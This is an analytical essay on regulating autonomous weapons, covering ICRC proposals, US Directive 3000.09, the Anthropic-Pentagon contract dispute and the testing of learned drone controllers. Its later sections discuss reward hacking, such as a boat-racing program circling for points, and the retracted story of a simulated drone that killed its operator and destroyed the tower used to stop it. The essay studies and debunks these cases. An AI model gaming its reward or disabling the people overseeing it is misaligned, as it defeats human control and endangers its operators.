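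The rule on civilians makes most of the other rows irrelevant for a munition over a town. Evacuating the town might not lift the restriction, because the houses would still be civilian objects. The munition could wait there if an operator had to approve each attack, because it would not be selecting and attacking targets without human intervention. In practice, the proposal would allow the "approve" setting over a town and forbid both the "veto" setting and attacks with no human role. The limits on time and area matter more in open country or at sea.

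The supervision rule leaves open what a weapon should do when jamming cuts its radio link. When supervision is not feasible, the ICRC requires a mechanism by which the weapon can destroy or disable itself. The ICRC says the weapon should stop functioning once it no longer serves its military purpose, but not that losing the link must cancel an attack. A treaty would have to settle this for loitering munitions, which may lose their link while their target is still lawful.

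The ICRC says that its limits are grounded in present practice, because militaries typically use autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, mostly where there are no civilians, and human operators supervise almost all of these weapons. This is a fair description of the systems that defend ships against missiles, but many loitering munitions have other uses. Of the 24 models that Bode and Watts studied, 14 were designed for use against people, and manufacturers advertised 18 for populated areas. The proposal would not ban models that need an operator's approval for each attack, but it would restrict them by preventing their users from switching to an autonomous mode over a town.

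### If machines became more accurate than soldiers

The most common argument for requiring meaningful human control is that it would protect civilians, because software may misjudge who is a lawful target. In an example from the ICRC, a civilian steals weapons from a military base. The law still protects him from attack if he wants to sell them, but not while he is helping the enemy, and the theft could look the same to a camera in either case.

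The argument that a treaty would protect civilians partly depends on how accurate the machines are. If tests showed that software mistook fewer buses for rocket launchers than soldiers did, refusing to use it could lead to more civilian deaths. But such tests are possible only because someone can check afterwards whether the object was a bus. There is no similar check for how many civilian deaths would be excessive for destroying a launcher. Better recognition would therefore weaken the civilian-protection argument, but people would still need to judge how much civilian harm is excessive.

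The dignity argument holds that letting a machine control whether a person lives or dies is wrong, however advanced the machine is and even if it makes no mistakes. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven attribute this view to the Holy See, among others. At the campaign's launch, Article 36's director, Thomas Nash, said that giving machines this power "crosses a fundamental moral line", according to International Business Times' *Rage Against The Machines*. Article 36 adds in its own paper that the law of war gets its force from people who could break the rules and choose to follow them, and it doubts that anyone would want a weapon with that freedom.

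A sceptic could answer that a mortar shell does not reason either, and that its victims are no better off because an officer ordered the attack. Defenders of the argument can reply that the officer at least considered that particular attack, whereas an autonomous munition applies a general description that somebody wrote earlier. I don't see how making the machines more accurate would defeat this reply, but the reply does have a drawback.

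If machines killed fewer civilians than soldiers do, a ban for the sake of dignity would mean accepting more civilian deaths. The dignity argument supports the ban on targeting people, but it gives little reason to restrict a munition that searches for unoccupied radars.

Even an accurate weapon could escalate a conflict. A munition launched shortly before a ceasefire could correctly identify a rocket launcher but destroy it after the ceasefire began. The ICRC warns of unforeseen interactions with enemy weapons, and two autonomous systems might exchange fire before a commander on either side had decided to fight. But the ICRC mentions escalation only briefly and gives no recorded case. The ceasefire example is also a stronger argument for a reliable way to call off an attack than for a ban.

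Greater accuracy could even strengthen the argument about proliferation, because it would make these weapons attractive to more states and armed groups. According to Bode and Watts, the number of states producing loitering munitions more than doubled between 2017 and mid-2022. *The machines must not choose who dies* (2026), an essay on the ICRC Humanitarian Law & Policy Blog, argues that automated force will do the most harm to the people least able to build or resist it.

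The war in Libya shows how hard it can be to establish whether a drone has attacked without human supervision. A UN panel reported in 2021 that forces affiliated with the Libyan government had used the Turkish Kargu-2 to attack militias without such supervision. The manufacturer replied that an operator carries out every mission, although it had earlier advertised "both autonomous and manual modes".

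Armed groups are unlikely to obey a treaty just because states have signed it. Article 36 expects a ban to work indirectly, by creating a stigma that discourages development even in states that do not join. The ICRC points to the large fall in landmine casualties since the 1997 treaty, while acknowledging that the mines have not disappeared. Autonomy may be harder to contain because part of it is software, which people can copy. Someone who wants to kill civilians can also use a munition that a person controls, so the proliferation argument supports export controls at least as strongly as it supports meaningful human control.

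### Whether the term is too vague

The main objection to meaningful human control is that the term is too vague to apply. UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, noted that people had begun using the phrase without Article 36's reference to individual attacks. Some might therefore mean control over weapon systems in general, and others control over particular functions.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a dispute over meaningful human control between Asaro, who wants an operator to decide on each attack shortly before it happens, and Roorda, who thinks commanders can keep enough control by following a proper targeting procedure before launch. Roorda's approach could allow a munition to choose and attack a target after waiting for an hour, which Asaro's rule would forbid. If a treaty required "meaningful human control" without defining it, both sides could claim to comply.

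Supporters reply that international humanitarian law already relies on judgment. The rule of proportionality prohibits an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage. Commanders have to apply this rule even though, as the advocacy group Article 36 points out, nobody can say exactly when harm becomes excessive, and lawyers and states interpret the rule differently.

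This reply shows that a standard can be legally binding without being precise. It is less helpful to a manufacturer, who needs to know before any attack what it may build. Other weapons treaties are often more specific. For example, one exception to the ban on cluster munitions requires a weapon to contain fewer than ten explosive submunitions, each designed to detect and attack a single object.

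The ICRC's proposal avoids much of the vagueness of "meaningful human control" by turning the principle into separate limits. In a 2024 submission to the UN secretary-general, the ICRC wrote that human control should guide the drafting of a treaty even if the text does not explicitly require it. An operator can tell more easily whether a town contains civilians than whether control is "meaningful". The proposed ban on unpredictable weapons is still vague because it depends on what counts as "sufficiently" understood. Engineers can measure how often a neural network fails in tests without being able to explain why it failed in any particular case, and the ICRC wants users to be able to do both.

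## The case for national rules without a treaty

A government can restrict its own autonomous weapons without signing a treaty. The United States does this mainly through Directive 3000.09 and does not currently support a ban, according to the Congressional Research Service. Opponents of a treaty argue that existing law already covers these weapons, that waiting for human approval is sometimes impractical, and that machines may harm fewer civilians than soldiers do.

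### Law that already applies

International humanitarian law governs every attack, whatever the weapon. A commander may not target civilians and must take feasible precautions to spare them. If a munition's software confuses crane lorries with rocket launchers, launching it over a busy building site is probably illegal already. A ban would therefore either repeat existing law or forbid attacks that it allows.

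National rules can also be more specific than a treaty and easier to update. Government lawyers can examine one weapon and its intended use, while treaty negotiators have to define whole classes of weapon. A defence ministry can rewrite a directive in months, whereas states have discussed autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons since 2014 without agreeing on a treaty.

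The main reply is that the law is general and each government interprets it for itself. Two governments could accept the same duty to take precautions, yet one could let a munition search for targets over a town for an hour while the other would forbid it. Banning some otherwise lawful attacks can also make sense, because a simple rule is easier to follow and to check. The landmine treaty forbids anti-personnel mines even where a careful commander could have laid them lawfully. A government can also replace its own directive at any time, while leaving a treaty takes longer and attracts more attention.

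### Jamming and speed

Jamming stops any munition that needs approval before it attacks, so a rule requiring approval would give the enemy a cheap defence. The Congressional Research Service says autonomous weapons are expected to be used mainly where communications are poor or absent. It also reports that senior US officials have said competitors may compel the United States to develop them.

Speed creates a different problem. If 20 attack drones are five kilometres from a base and flying towards it at 250 kilometres per hour, they will arrive in 72 seconds. An operator who needs ten seconds to check each drone and approve an interception can deal with only seven of them. If the interceptors choose their own targets, they can engage all 20 while the operator watches for mistakes.

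Supporters of a treaty can answer that these problems justify much less autonomy than they first seem to. The base fires at objects in the air, where there is usually little else to hit. A munition that finds a parked rocket launcher can often circle while the operator decides. If the operator expects to lose the link, they can choose the target first and let the software complete the dive. Jamming is therefore a better argument for automating the end of an attack than for automating the choice of target.

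This answer fails when a mobile launcher appears after the link is lost. If nobody can approve the attack, the launcher may escape and later fire on a city. Treaty supporters have to accept that risk and argue that mistaken attacks by unsupervised weapons would be worse. A country under missile attack may reasonably weigh those risks differently from one at peace.

### Whether machines would spare more civilians

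The roboticist Ronald Arkin made the best-known humanitarian argument for autonomous weapons in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010). A soldier at a checkpoint may have a second or two to decide whether an approaching car carries a bomb or a family. The soldier could be killed while waiting, but a robot can wait because only a machine is lost if it is destroyed. Anger and a desire for revenge also wouldn't affect its decisions. Arkin cited an army survey of American troops in Iraq in which fewer than half agreed that non-combatants should be treated with dignity and respect. He argued that an imperfect machine could still save lives if it did better than the people it replaced.

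In a 2018 paper on the humanitarian benefits of autonomous weapons, quoted by the Congressional Research Service, the US government argued that automated functions can let weapons strike "more accurately and with less risk of collateral damage".

The argument from fear is less convincing for loitering munitions than for checkpoints. The operator of a remotely controlled munition may be many kilometres from the target, and the munition is expendable whether or not a person controls it, so remote control already provides much of the benefit that Arkin describes. Automating the decision could still help if the operator is exhausted or worried about friendly troops near the target, but this advantage is narrower.

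Accuracy is also ambiguous, because a weapon can hit the point it aims at and still hit the wrong target. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* describes a mistaken American strike on a girls' school in Iran, which the military had labelled a military facility, reportedly because its data were out of date. A more precise weapon would still have hit the school. But the case does not prove that human approval works either, since NOTUS does not report that the weapon chose the school by itself.

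A fair test would compare mistakes made by machines and human operators in the same scenes, including some with decoys and civilians. In 2013, Arkin himself supported a moratorium until machines could do better than soldiers. His argument is a reason to keep testing autonomous weapons rather than rule them out forever, but it does not justify using them before they pass.

### How Directive 3000.09 works

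The directive does not require a person to approve each attack. It defines autonomous weapons as ones that can attack without further human intervention, and sets out how officials may approve such weapons. Many people nevertheless believe that it requires a human in the loop, and a Defense Department official told NOTUS in June 2026 that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop". That is true only if launching a weapon is enough to put a person in the loop, a standard that almost any weapon would meet.

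The requirement is that a weapon's design leave room for "appropriate levels of human judgment" when people use force with it. According to the Congressional Research Service, the US position in 2018 was that no single level suits every weapon, and that the right level can differ even between functions of the same weapon. Human judgment here means involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use a weapon, not manual control of it. A commander could study an empty stretch of desert, allow a munition to search for targets there for two hours, and arguably meet the standard without seeing the vehicle it destroys. The advocacy group Article 36 would reject that because it wants people to consider each attack.

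Some of the directive's other requirements are more definite. Operators must be able to see what the weapon is doing, understand which actions it will take by itself, and switch its functions on and off. A weapon that cannot complete an attack within the intended time and area must stop or request operator input. If jamming prevents the request, it must stop. But a munition that loses its link may continue an attack that is still within those limits.

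**Deciding which weapons need senior review.** The directive exempts several kinds of weapon from approval by senior officials. The examples below show how its rules would apply.

| Weapon | Senior review? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A munition that can attack only targets an operator has selected | No | It is semi-autonomous |
| The same munition with an extra mode in which it selects targets | Yes | It has an autonomous mode |
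| Supervised interceptors that protect a staffed base from a drone raid | No | They defend people against attacking objects |
| Supervised interceptors that protect deployed drones | No | They defend uncrewed vehicles against attacking objects |
| A supervised munition that hunts rocket launchers behind enemy lines | Yes | It is not defending a base or vehicle |
| A device that disables equipment without lethal or physical force | No | It is non-lethal and used only against objects |

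Most loitering munitions on sale would probably be exempt from senior review, because their manufacturers advertise them as needing human approval for each strike. They would still need testing and a legal review, and officials would have to record why the exemption applied. The exemption depends on how the department intends to use the weapon, so the written description of its modes is very important.

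The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve any other autonomous weapon before formal development begins. They check that the design allows appropriate human judgment and accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets. They also require a preliminary legal review and a plan for realistic tests.

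The weapon needs a second approval before troops use it in operations. For this review, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the research official, and the reviewers need test results instead of plans. The tests must include possible enemy interference and show that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly to correct unintended behaviour. Lawyers must also complete their review. A weapon labelled a prototype still needs this approval if troops use it in operations.

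The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior reviews if there is an "urgent military need", but the requirements for human judgment, testing and compliance with the law of war still apply. The *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, available in AGORA, now requires the secretary to notify the defense committees in Congress within 30 days of a waiver. The notice must give the reason, describe the weapon and say how long the waiver should last. Congress may still learn about the weapon only after troops have started using it.

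Engineers must retest a weapon whenever it changes, including when machine learning changes how it operates. If they retrain an approved munition's learned controller to handle stronger winds, they must check that the munition can still break off an attack, even if its targeting software is the same as before. The weapon needs a new senior review only if it has changed so much that the old approval no longer covers it. Better wind handling might not require a new review, but adding trucks to a list of permitted targets probably would.

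These rules are difficult to apply to a controller that keeps learning during a mission, because nobody can run a full set of tests between adjustments. They are much easier to apply if engineers freeze the software before launch. The directive also requires tests to confirm that engineers can reprogram the software rapidly, so a department that wants to make rapid changes will need ways to repeat its safety tests quickly.

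### "Any lawful use" and the Anthropic dispute

On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to require that AI suppliers accept "any lawful use" of their models, according to *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026). Under this policy, a company may not use its contract to prohibit uses that the law allows. The policy turns the argument from existing law into a condition for suppliers and leaves the government to decide what "lawful" means.

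Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models, refused contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against using the models in fully autonomous weapons and for mass surveillance of Americans. The department designated the company a supply-chain risk. Liang calls the department's actions in February and March coercive and unprecedented.

In August a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September an appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation made under a different law. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (2026). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case (The Next Web, *Anthropic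 asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, 2026). The appeals court's ruling still stood in mid-November.

The dispute concerned language models such as Claude, not flight controllers. The military uses these models to analyse large amounts of data and help identify targets, and NOTUS says Claude reportedly helped to organise 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours of the American campaign against Iran. It is debatable whether software that only recommends targets belongs under a directive on weapons, which is one reason CSIS wants a wider definition. The dispute matters because a supplier's contract can set an outside limit on autonomous weapons, and the government has shown that it will punish a company for insisting on such a limit.

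An elected government is accountable for military decisions in a way that a company is not, and commanders need to know that a supplier will not disable their software during a war. These are reasonable points in the government's favor, but they are not reasons to exempt it from outside limits, which Congress could set by law.

### The order to rewrite the directive

The 90-day deadline for updating Directive 3000.09 comes from the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which also requires a yearly review. It orders national security agencies to speed up their use of AI by "eliminating unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". Agencies are to end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. One policy is that companies must not be able to disable or substantially change a military AI system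 without the government's approval.

Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) interprets the memorandum as a shift in priority from cautious governance to speed. This fairly describes its priorities, though the memorandum also requires AI systems to be reliable and controllable, orders rigorous testing, and keeps commanders responsible for lawful use. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and correct it when necessary. Because the memorandum doesn't specify how much human judgment an attack requires, the rewrite could keep the 2023 standard, tighten it or weaken it.

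Senator Gallego (2026) responded with six questions and asked for answers by 26 June. He asked how the new directive would prevent friendly fire and protect civilians in countries that host US forces. He also asked whether the department had assigned staff to study civilian harm while it developed and fielded these weapons. NOTUS reported the following week that he had not yet received a reply.

Gallego's letter includes an argument that should also appeal to officials who care mainly about military strength. If an American weapon kills civilians in an allied country, that country's government may close its bases or airspace to US forces. An enemy could therefore try to cause such an accident by manipulating a weapon that the Pentagon had fielded too quickly. In that case, skipping tests to increase US military power would partly undermine that goal.

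The deadline for the new directive was 3 September 2026. The department does not appear to have published a replacement for the 2023 version by early December. It may have missed the deadline or issued a new version without announcing it. The law requires the secretary to tell the defense committees about any change within 30 days and explain the reasons, so the committees could know about a revision before the public does.

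### What the Senate proposed

The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the annual defense bill on 10 June, five days after the president's order. According to Liang, the draft would write the directive's review process into law and add more specific rules for autonomous weapons:

- **Supervision:** operators must be able to supervise the weapon and receive enough data to do so.
- **Termination:** operators must have a way to intervene or end an attack, and fail-safe mechanisms must let them take manual control.
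- **Records:** the system must keep its target-selection data and logic.
- **Incidents:** the department must maintain a collection of reports on failures, unintended behaviour and near misses.

The draft would also prohibit using AI to decide to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) reports that the draft incorporates much of a separate bill from Senator Mark Kelly, who wanted to ensure that people keep authority over lethal force. But the committee largely endorsed the Pentagon's plans for autonomous weapons and urged the department to "maximize uses" of the technology.

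The proposed records would be particularly useful to investigators. If a munition destroyed a bus, they could examine what its software had detected and why it chose that target. The directive already requires transparent and auditable technology, but the Senate draft is more specific about which records to keep. A munition that destroys itself would have to transmit its records first. Jamming might prevent that, so the rule could be hardest to meet in the attacks where investigators most need the records.

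The draft would not put a person in the loop either. Liang describes the rules as an attempt to explain "appropriate levels of human judgment", while NOTUS finds that the text does not specify what that judgment would involve. Both are partly right, because the draft requires operators to have certain tools, such as a way to end an attack, but does not specify what they must know or decide before an attack begins.

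The House committee's version, approved on 5 June, was less detailed and left more to the Pentagon, telling it to consider many of the same issues when it updated the directive. The two chambers had to agree on one text before it could become law. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), dated 8 December, has no equivalent of the Senate rules in its title on research and testing. This is weak evidence that negotiators dropped the rules, because they could appear elsewhere in such a large bill. The text was still a bill at that date, and the Senate rules did not yet bind the Pentagon.

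### A command for autonomous warfare

On 30 September Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command to help the whole of the armed forces adopt drones and other robotic systems faster. Led by a four-star officer, the command would both buy weapons and use them in operations. Vincent (2026) reports in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* that a temporary team called Project Agincourt is preparing the command. The team will link operators with companies so that they can change weapons quickly, and will move decisions and money closer to front-line units.

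The target date for the Pentagon's Autonomous Warfare Command is 1 October 2027. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a memo of 30 November set 7 January 2027 as the deadline for nominating the commander. A new command of this kind needs authority from Congress, and the Senate Armed Services Committee's summary of its draft lists permission for a similar one. According to the memo, the secretary can delegate powers he already has if Congress does not legislate.

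The present directive would still cover the command, since it applies throughout the department and to every method of buying weapons. But a unit that updates its drones every few weeks will find repeated testing for these reviews slow, especially if each update includes newly trained software. Reviewers might reasonably approve a range of future changes in advance, as long as that range is narrow enough to test.

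### Whether the Pentagon can restrain itself

Internal review can stop some bad weapons because commanders do not want them. A munition that attacks the wrong vehicles wastes ammunition and may kill friendly troops. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official whose job was to update the directive in 2022, told NOTUS that he was not very worried about the rewrite because he trusts the military to prioritise reliability. His point about the military's interests is sound, though he is not a neutral judge of a policy he worked on. He also sees an opportunity for Congress to pass a law that keeps people central to decisions about force.

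However, the military's interest in reliability does not protect human control. A munition could almost always identify rocket launchers correctly and work without a radio link, yet give the commander no say over which launcher it attacks or when. It would pass a reliability test, and its independence would make it more useful under jamming. Reviewers could reject it only for leaving too little room for human judgment, and the standard of "appropriate" human judgment is flexible enough for them to approve it.

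The reviewers also work under a defense secretary who wants to field weapons faster, and his deputy can waive their review. Requiring separate approvals from policy, technical and military officials makes it harder for one enthusiastic office to push a weapon through, but it offers less protection when the pressure comes from the top of the department.

Testing needs people and money as well as rules. The Pentagon's 2026 budget request proposed a two-thirds cut to the office that oversees operational testing, Liang reports, while the Senate draft would give that office more work. Bureaucracy Times' *Pentagon Pushes Battlefield AI While Oversight Plan Falls Behind Its Own Targets* (2026) describes an audit by the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal spending for Congress. The audit found that the Pentagon's AI oversight office was 70 percent understaffed and that nearly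 half of its plan for responsible AI was unfinished. These figures come second-hand from a small news site. If they are correct, the department is expanding its use of AI faster than its ability to oversee that use.

Outsiders cannot easily judge how strict the reviews are. The department has disclosed little about how it applies the directive or which weapons it has reviewed, according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy*. Congress has required annual reports on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons through 2029. Publishing even the number of approvals, rejections and waivers would give the public much better evidence than official assurances.

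On present evidence, the directive is a useful check on unreliable weapons but only weakly limits how much of the decision to attack can be left to a machine. A law like the Senate draft would be stronger because a defense secretary could not rewrite it alone. It would still bind only the United States and allow weapons that choose and attack targets without human approval.

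## Whether a learned controller behaves as expected outside its simulation

Pentagon reviewers rely on tests to reject unreliable weapons, so a weapon's behaviour in tests must predict its behaviour in use. With a learned controller, that prediction can fail because the simulator differs from the real world or because the reward function does not match what its designer wanted. A more accurate simulator reduces only the first problem, because a controller trained with a faulty reward function still learns the wrong behaviour.

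### Where simulators go wrong

A simulator calculates each moment of a flight from the moment before, so small errors add up. *How to Model Your Crazyflie Brushless* (Gräfe, Scherer and colleagues, 2026) measures how quickly this happens for a research drone that weighs about 44 grams. The researchers recorded the motor commands from real manoeuvres and gave them to their simulator. The simulated drone matched the real one for about 200 milliseconds and then drifted away. Small errors in the modelled centre of gravity had a particularly large effect, and the simulator also left out aerodynamics.

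A fifth of a second can be enough because a controller gets new sensor readings many times a second and keeps correcting its course. A controller that Gräfe and colleagues trained in this simulator made the real drone do two backflips in a row. Errors are more serious when they make the controller's own corrections harmful.

Delay is one reason a learned controller may behave differently outside its simulation. If a drone tilts to the right and the correction takes effect late, the drone may already be swinging back, so the correction pushes it too far to the left. The next correction is also late, and the drone starts to rock from side to side.

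*Deep Reinforcement Learning Attitude Control of Fixed-Wing UAVs Using Proximal Policy Optimization* (Bøhn, Coates and colleagues, 2019), a simulation-only study by a Norwegian team, reported that its learned controller coped well even with severe wind and turbulence. The team later flew a new controller on a real 3.8-kilogram aircraft, as described in *Data-Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Attitude Control of Fixed-Wing UAVs* (Bøhn, Coates and colleagues, 2021). The first flights produced oscillations that had not appeared in the simulator, and they were so severe that the team had to halve the controller's commands to keep the aircraft in the air.

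The team first suspected that the simulator exaggerated how quickly the aircraft's movements die down on their own, but correcting for this helped only a little. Training with a delay of 100 milliseconds between a command and its effect almost eliminated the oscillations. However, the team had estimated the real delay at about 10 milliseconds and believed it was much shorter than 100, so they may not have found the whole cause.

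Two other faults appeared only in flight. The aircraft rolled more slowly to the left than to the right because the simulator overstated the propeller's twisting force. It also held its tilt slightly off the requested angle. No change to the training fully fixed this, but the team could cancel the error by adding a correction to the requested angle.

After these fixes, the controller performed about as well as a widely used conventional autopilot, apart from the steady error in tilt. It also flew in wind averaging about 12.5 metres per second, 70 percent of the aircraft's cruising speed, and on an aircraft repaired with a new wing and duct tape. This is good evidence that a learned controller can handle real wind and a changed aircraft. But it took repeated flight tests to make the controller reliable, and a pilot was ready to switch it off throughout.

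Sensors are harder to simulate than movement. *E2E-Fly* (2026) describes a training system for small drones that simulates sensor noise, but acknowledges that real noise is difficult to model. Kaufmann and colleagues found that their simulator's errors in predicting how the racing drone moved were largely repeatable, while the drone's errors in estimating its own position were random. They had to measure both kinds of error on the real course.

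A sensor can also stop working properly. The drone that won in Abu Dhabi sometimes turned so hard that it exceeded the range of its accelerometer, the sensor that measures acceleration. The controller then received wrong information about the drone's position, which caused several crashes in testing. Bahnam and colleagues also found that bent camera cables had corrupted between 8 and 75 percent of the images on ten flights. The drone completed the course with half of its images corrupted. On the flight with 75 percent corrupted, it travelled more than 25 metres without a valid image and passed one gate, but hit the next while the controller was again relying on wrong information about its position.

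### Training on many simulated aircraft

The usual remedy for the simulation gap is domain randomisation, or changing the simulation between practice flights. The drone may be slightly heavier on one flight and have weaker motors on the next. A controller that depends on the exact properties of one simulated drone scores badly on the others, so training favours behaviour that works across the range. Engineers hope the real aircraft falls within that range or close to it.

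In *One Net to Rule Them All*, Ferede, Blaha and colleagues (2025) tested how much variation a controller needs in training. They trained controllers for a small and a large racing drone, with the simulated drone's properties either kept fixed or varied by up to 10, 20 or 30 percent. Each controller then made three real 12-second flights around a figure-eight course, and the team repeated every flight in the simulator from the same starting position. The table shows how many gates the drones passed.

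| Variation in training | Small drone, simulated | Small drone, real | Large drone, simulated | Large drone, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46 | 5–7 | 59–60 | 8–13 |
| 10% | 46 | 38–39 | 58 | 46–47 |
| 20% | 43 | 35–36 | 58 | 48–49 |
| 30% | 41 | 37 | 48 | 41–42 |

Before these flights, the small drone's controller trained without variation had crashed in only 0.6 percent of 1,000 simulated flights. It looked like one of the best controllers in the simulator, but it performed worst in real flight. Training with some variation fixed most of the problem, while more variation made the drones slower. Each controller flew only three times, but a drop from 46 gates to 7 or fewer is too large to be bad luck.

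Even the controllers trained with variation passed fewer gates than they had in simulation. External cameras tracked the drones' positions, so the experiment also left out much of the difficulty of sensing. A drone that had to work out its own position might have done worse.

Variation in training helps only if it covers the differences the controller will meet. Controllers trained for one of the drones crashed in almost every simulated flight of the other, even with 30 percent variation. *GzDRL* (2026) describes a simulated drone trained to balance a pole. Over 1,000 varied test flights, the controller trained with variation scored an average of 643, compared with 440 for the one trained without it. But these tests varied the same properties as the training, so they show only that the controller tolerates the kinds of differences it was trained on.

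Engineers can also vary what the camera sees during training. *Deep Drone Racing* (2019) reports that training image software with varied light, backgrounds, viewpoints and gates helped a drone fly in places it had not seen before. Engineers still have to think of each thing that might change, since varying the light does not prepare a drone for smoke.

Bahnam and colleagues found that their drone's real lap times closely matched the simulated ones. The simulator predicted crash rates, which matter more for a weapon, less accurately because it did not model errors in the drone's vision well.

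Conventional controllers have a similar weakness, since engineers design them around assumptions about the aircraft. Kaufmann and colleagues found that conventional controllers did as well as their learned racing controller or better under ideal conditions, but that their performance collapsed when those conditions no longer held. The simulation gap is therefore a reason to test learned controllers in real flight, but it does not show that conventional ones are safer.

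### When the reward function is wrong

Suppose a company wants a drone to photograph a building site and then land. The designer gives it 1 point for every second over the site and 20 points for landing, which ends the flight. The survey takes 30 seconds, so a drone that does the job properly earns 30 + 20 = 50 points. If training flights stop after 100 seconds, a drone that stays over the site the whole time earns 100. Training therefore favours a controller that never lands. A controller that can track time could earn almost 120 by landing in the last second, but it would waste just as much battery.

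These totals leave out the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less. Adding one, applied each second, changes the result:

| Behaviour | No discount | Discount factor 0.99 | Discount factor 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land immediately | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Survey for 30 seconds, then land | 50 | 41 | 10.4 |
| Stay for 100 seconds | 100 | 63 | 10.0 |

With a factor of 0.9, the drone does best by landing immediately without surveying anything. The behaviour the designer wanted is not the best option in any column.

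A better reward function would divide the site into 30 patches and give 1 point for the first photograph of each. Without a discount, the full survey would still earn 50 points, while staying for 100 seconds would earn only 30. But the drone might now fly so fast that it blurs its photographs, unless the designer also checks their sharpness. With a discount factor of 0.9, it would still land immediately.

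Real researchers face the same problem. *VisFly-Lab* (2026) reports that racing drones may hover near a gate unless they get a separate reward for passing through it. A textbook, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), treats such faults as a common practical issue and gives the example of a drone that earns points for radio coverage by hovering near users while its battery runs dangerously low. The best-known case comes from a computer game described in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). A program that was supposed to win a boat race instead circled in a lagoon, hitting the same three targets repeatedly. Its boat kept catching fire and never finished the race, but the program scored on average 20 percent more than human players.

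The game itself gave points for hitting targets, and the researchers had assumed that a high score would mean finishing the race. In other cases, designers add rewards along the way because a program rewarded only for finishing rarely finishes, so it has almost nothing to learn from. DeepMind (2020) explains that these added rewards can change which behaviour scores best.

Experts write faulty reward functions even for simple tasks. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues asked 30 reinforcement learning experts to train a program on a small grid. The program had to keep itself fed for as long as possible but could eat only when it was not thirsty, so it had to move between food and water. Fifty-three percent of the experts wrote reward functions whose highest-scoring behaviour differed significantly from what they wanted.

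Booth and colleagues trace many of these errors to experts judging how good each situation was by itself, whereas training adds up the rewards over time. The survey drone's designer made this mistake. Landing is better than being over the site, so 20 points for landing and 1 point for each second over the site seem sensible, but 100 seconds over the site earns 100 points.

Faults in a reward function can do more harm as the program trained on it becomes more capable. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, built four simulated tasks with known faults in the rewards. Programs with larger networks or longer training often scored higher on the faulty reward and lower on the real goal. Sometimes the behaviour changed suddenly once the program passed a certain level of ability. Engineers who enlarge a controller that has always behaved well therefore cannot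 assume that its reward function is still safe.

Watching a controller fly will reveal many of these faults, such as a survey drone never landing. The faults that remain are those that appear only in rare situations or that look like good performance on the engineers' measure. The best protection is to measure the real goal, such as the number of sharp photographs, separately from the reward.

### The drone that attacked its operator

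At a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in 2023, Colonel Tucker Hamilton of the US Air Force told a story about a simulated drone tasked with destroying air-defence missile sites. A human had the final say over each attack. According to the Society's summary, quoted in Willison (2023), the drone had learned in training that destroying the missiles was the preferred result, and it treated the operator's refusals as interference and attacked the operator. Aviacionline quotes a further part of the story, in which the drone destroyed the communication tower that the operator used to stop it.

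The story spread widely as a report of a real test, but Demarest (2023) reports in *Air Force official’s musings on rogue drone targeting humans go viral* that an Air Force spokesperson then said the service had run no such simulation. Hamilton told the Society that he "misspoke" and had been describing a thought experiment. In the Society's correction, reproduced in Daily Kos' *AI Drone Operator Frags Its Commanding Officer*, he said "We've never run that experiment" but called the outcome plausible.

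The story describes a real fault in a reward function, but it is not evidence that any drone has behaved this way, or of how likely that is. Suppose a drone earns 10 points for each site it destroys and nothing for obeying, and the operator forbids four of ten attacks. An obedient drone earns 60 points, while one that silences the operator and destroys all ten sites earns 100.

A drone could learn this only if its simulator let it destroy the operator or the tower and keep attacking afterwards, and only if it tried doing so during training. If it needed approval for every attack, killing the operator would prevent it from earning any more points. The story therefore makes sense only for a drone that can attack unless someone stops it, or that can ignore a refusal.

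The designer could remove the incentive by giving 10 points for each refusal that the drone obeys. Obedience would then earn 100 points as well. But the drone might learn to propose bad targets, because obeying a refusal would earn as many points as a successful attack. A separate mechanism that blocks unauthorised attacks and that the learned software cannot change would be safer than points.

The thought experiment also concerns software that chooses targets. A controller that only steers around obstacles, like the one researchers trained for a loitering munition, does not choose targets. A faulty reward could make it fly dangerously, but it could not use a list of distances to obstacles to plan an attack on its operator.

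Known cases of programs exploiting faulty rewards are typically benign, according to *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026). This is only mildly reassuring about weapons, because a program that does this in a boat-racing game, for example, cannot hurt anyone.

### What test flights can prove

If a controller fails on 1 percent of its flights, the chance of 300 flights in a row without a failure is

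0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049

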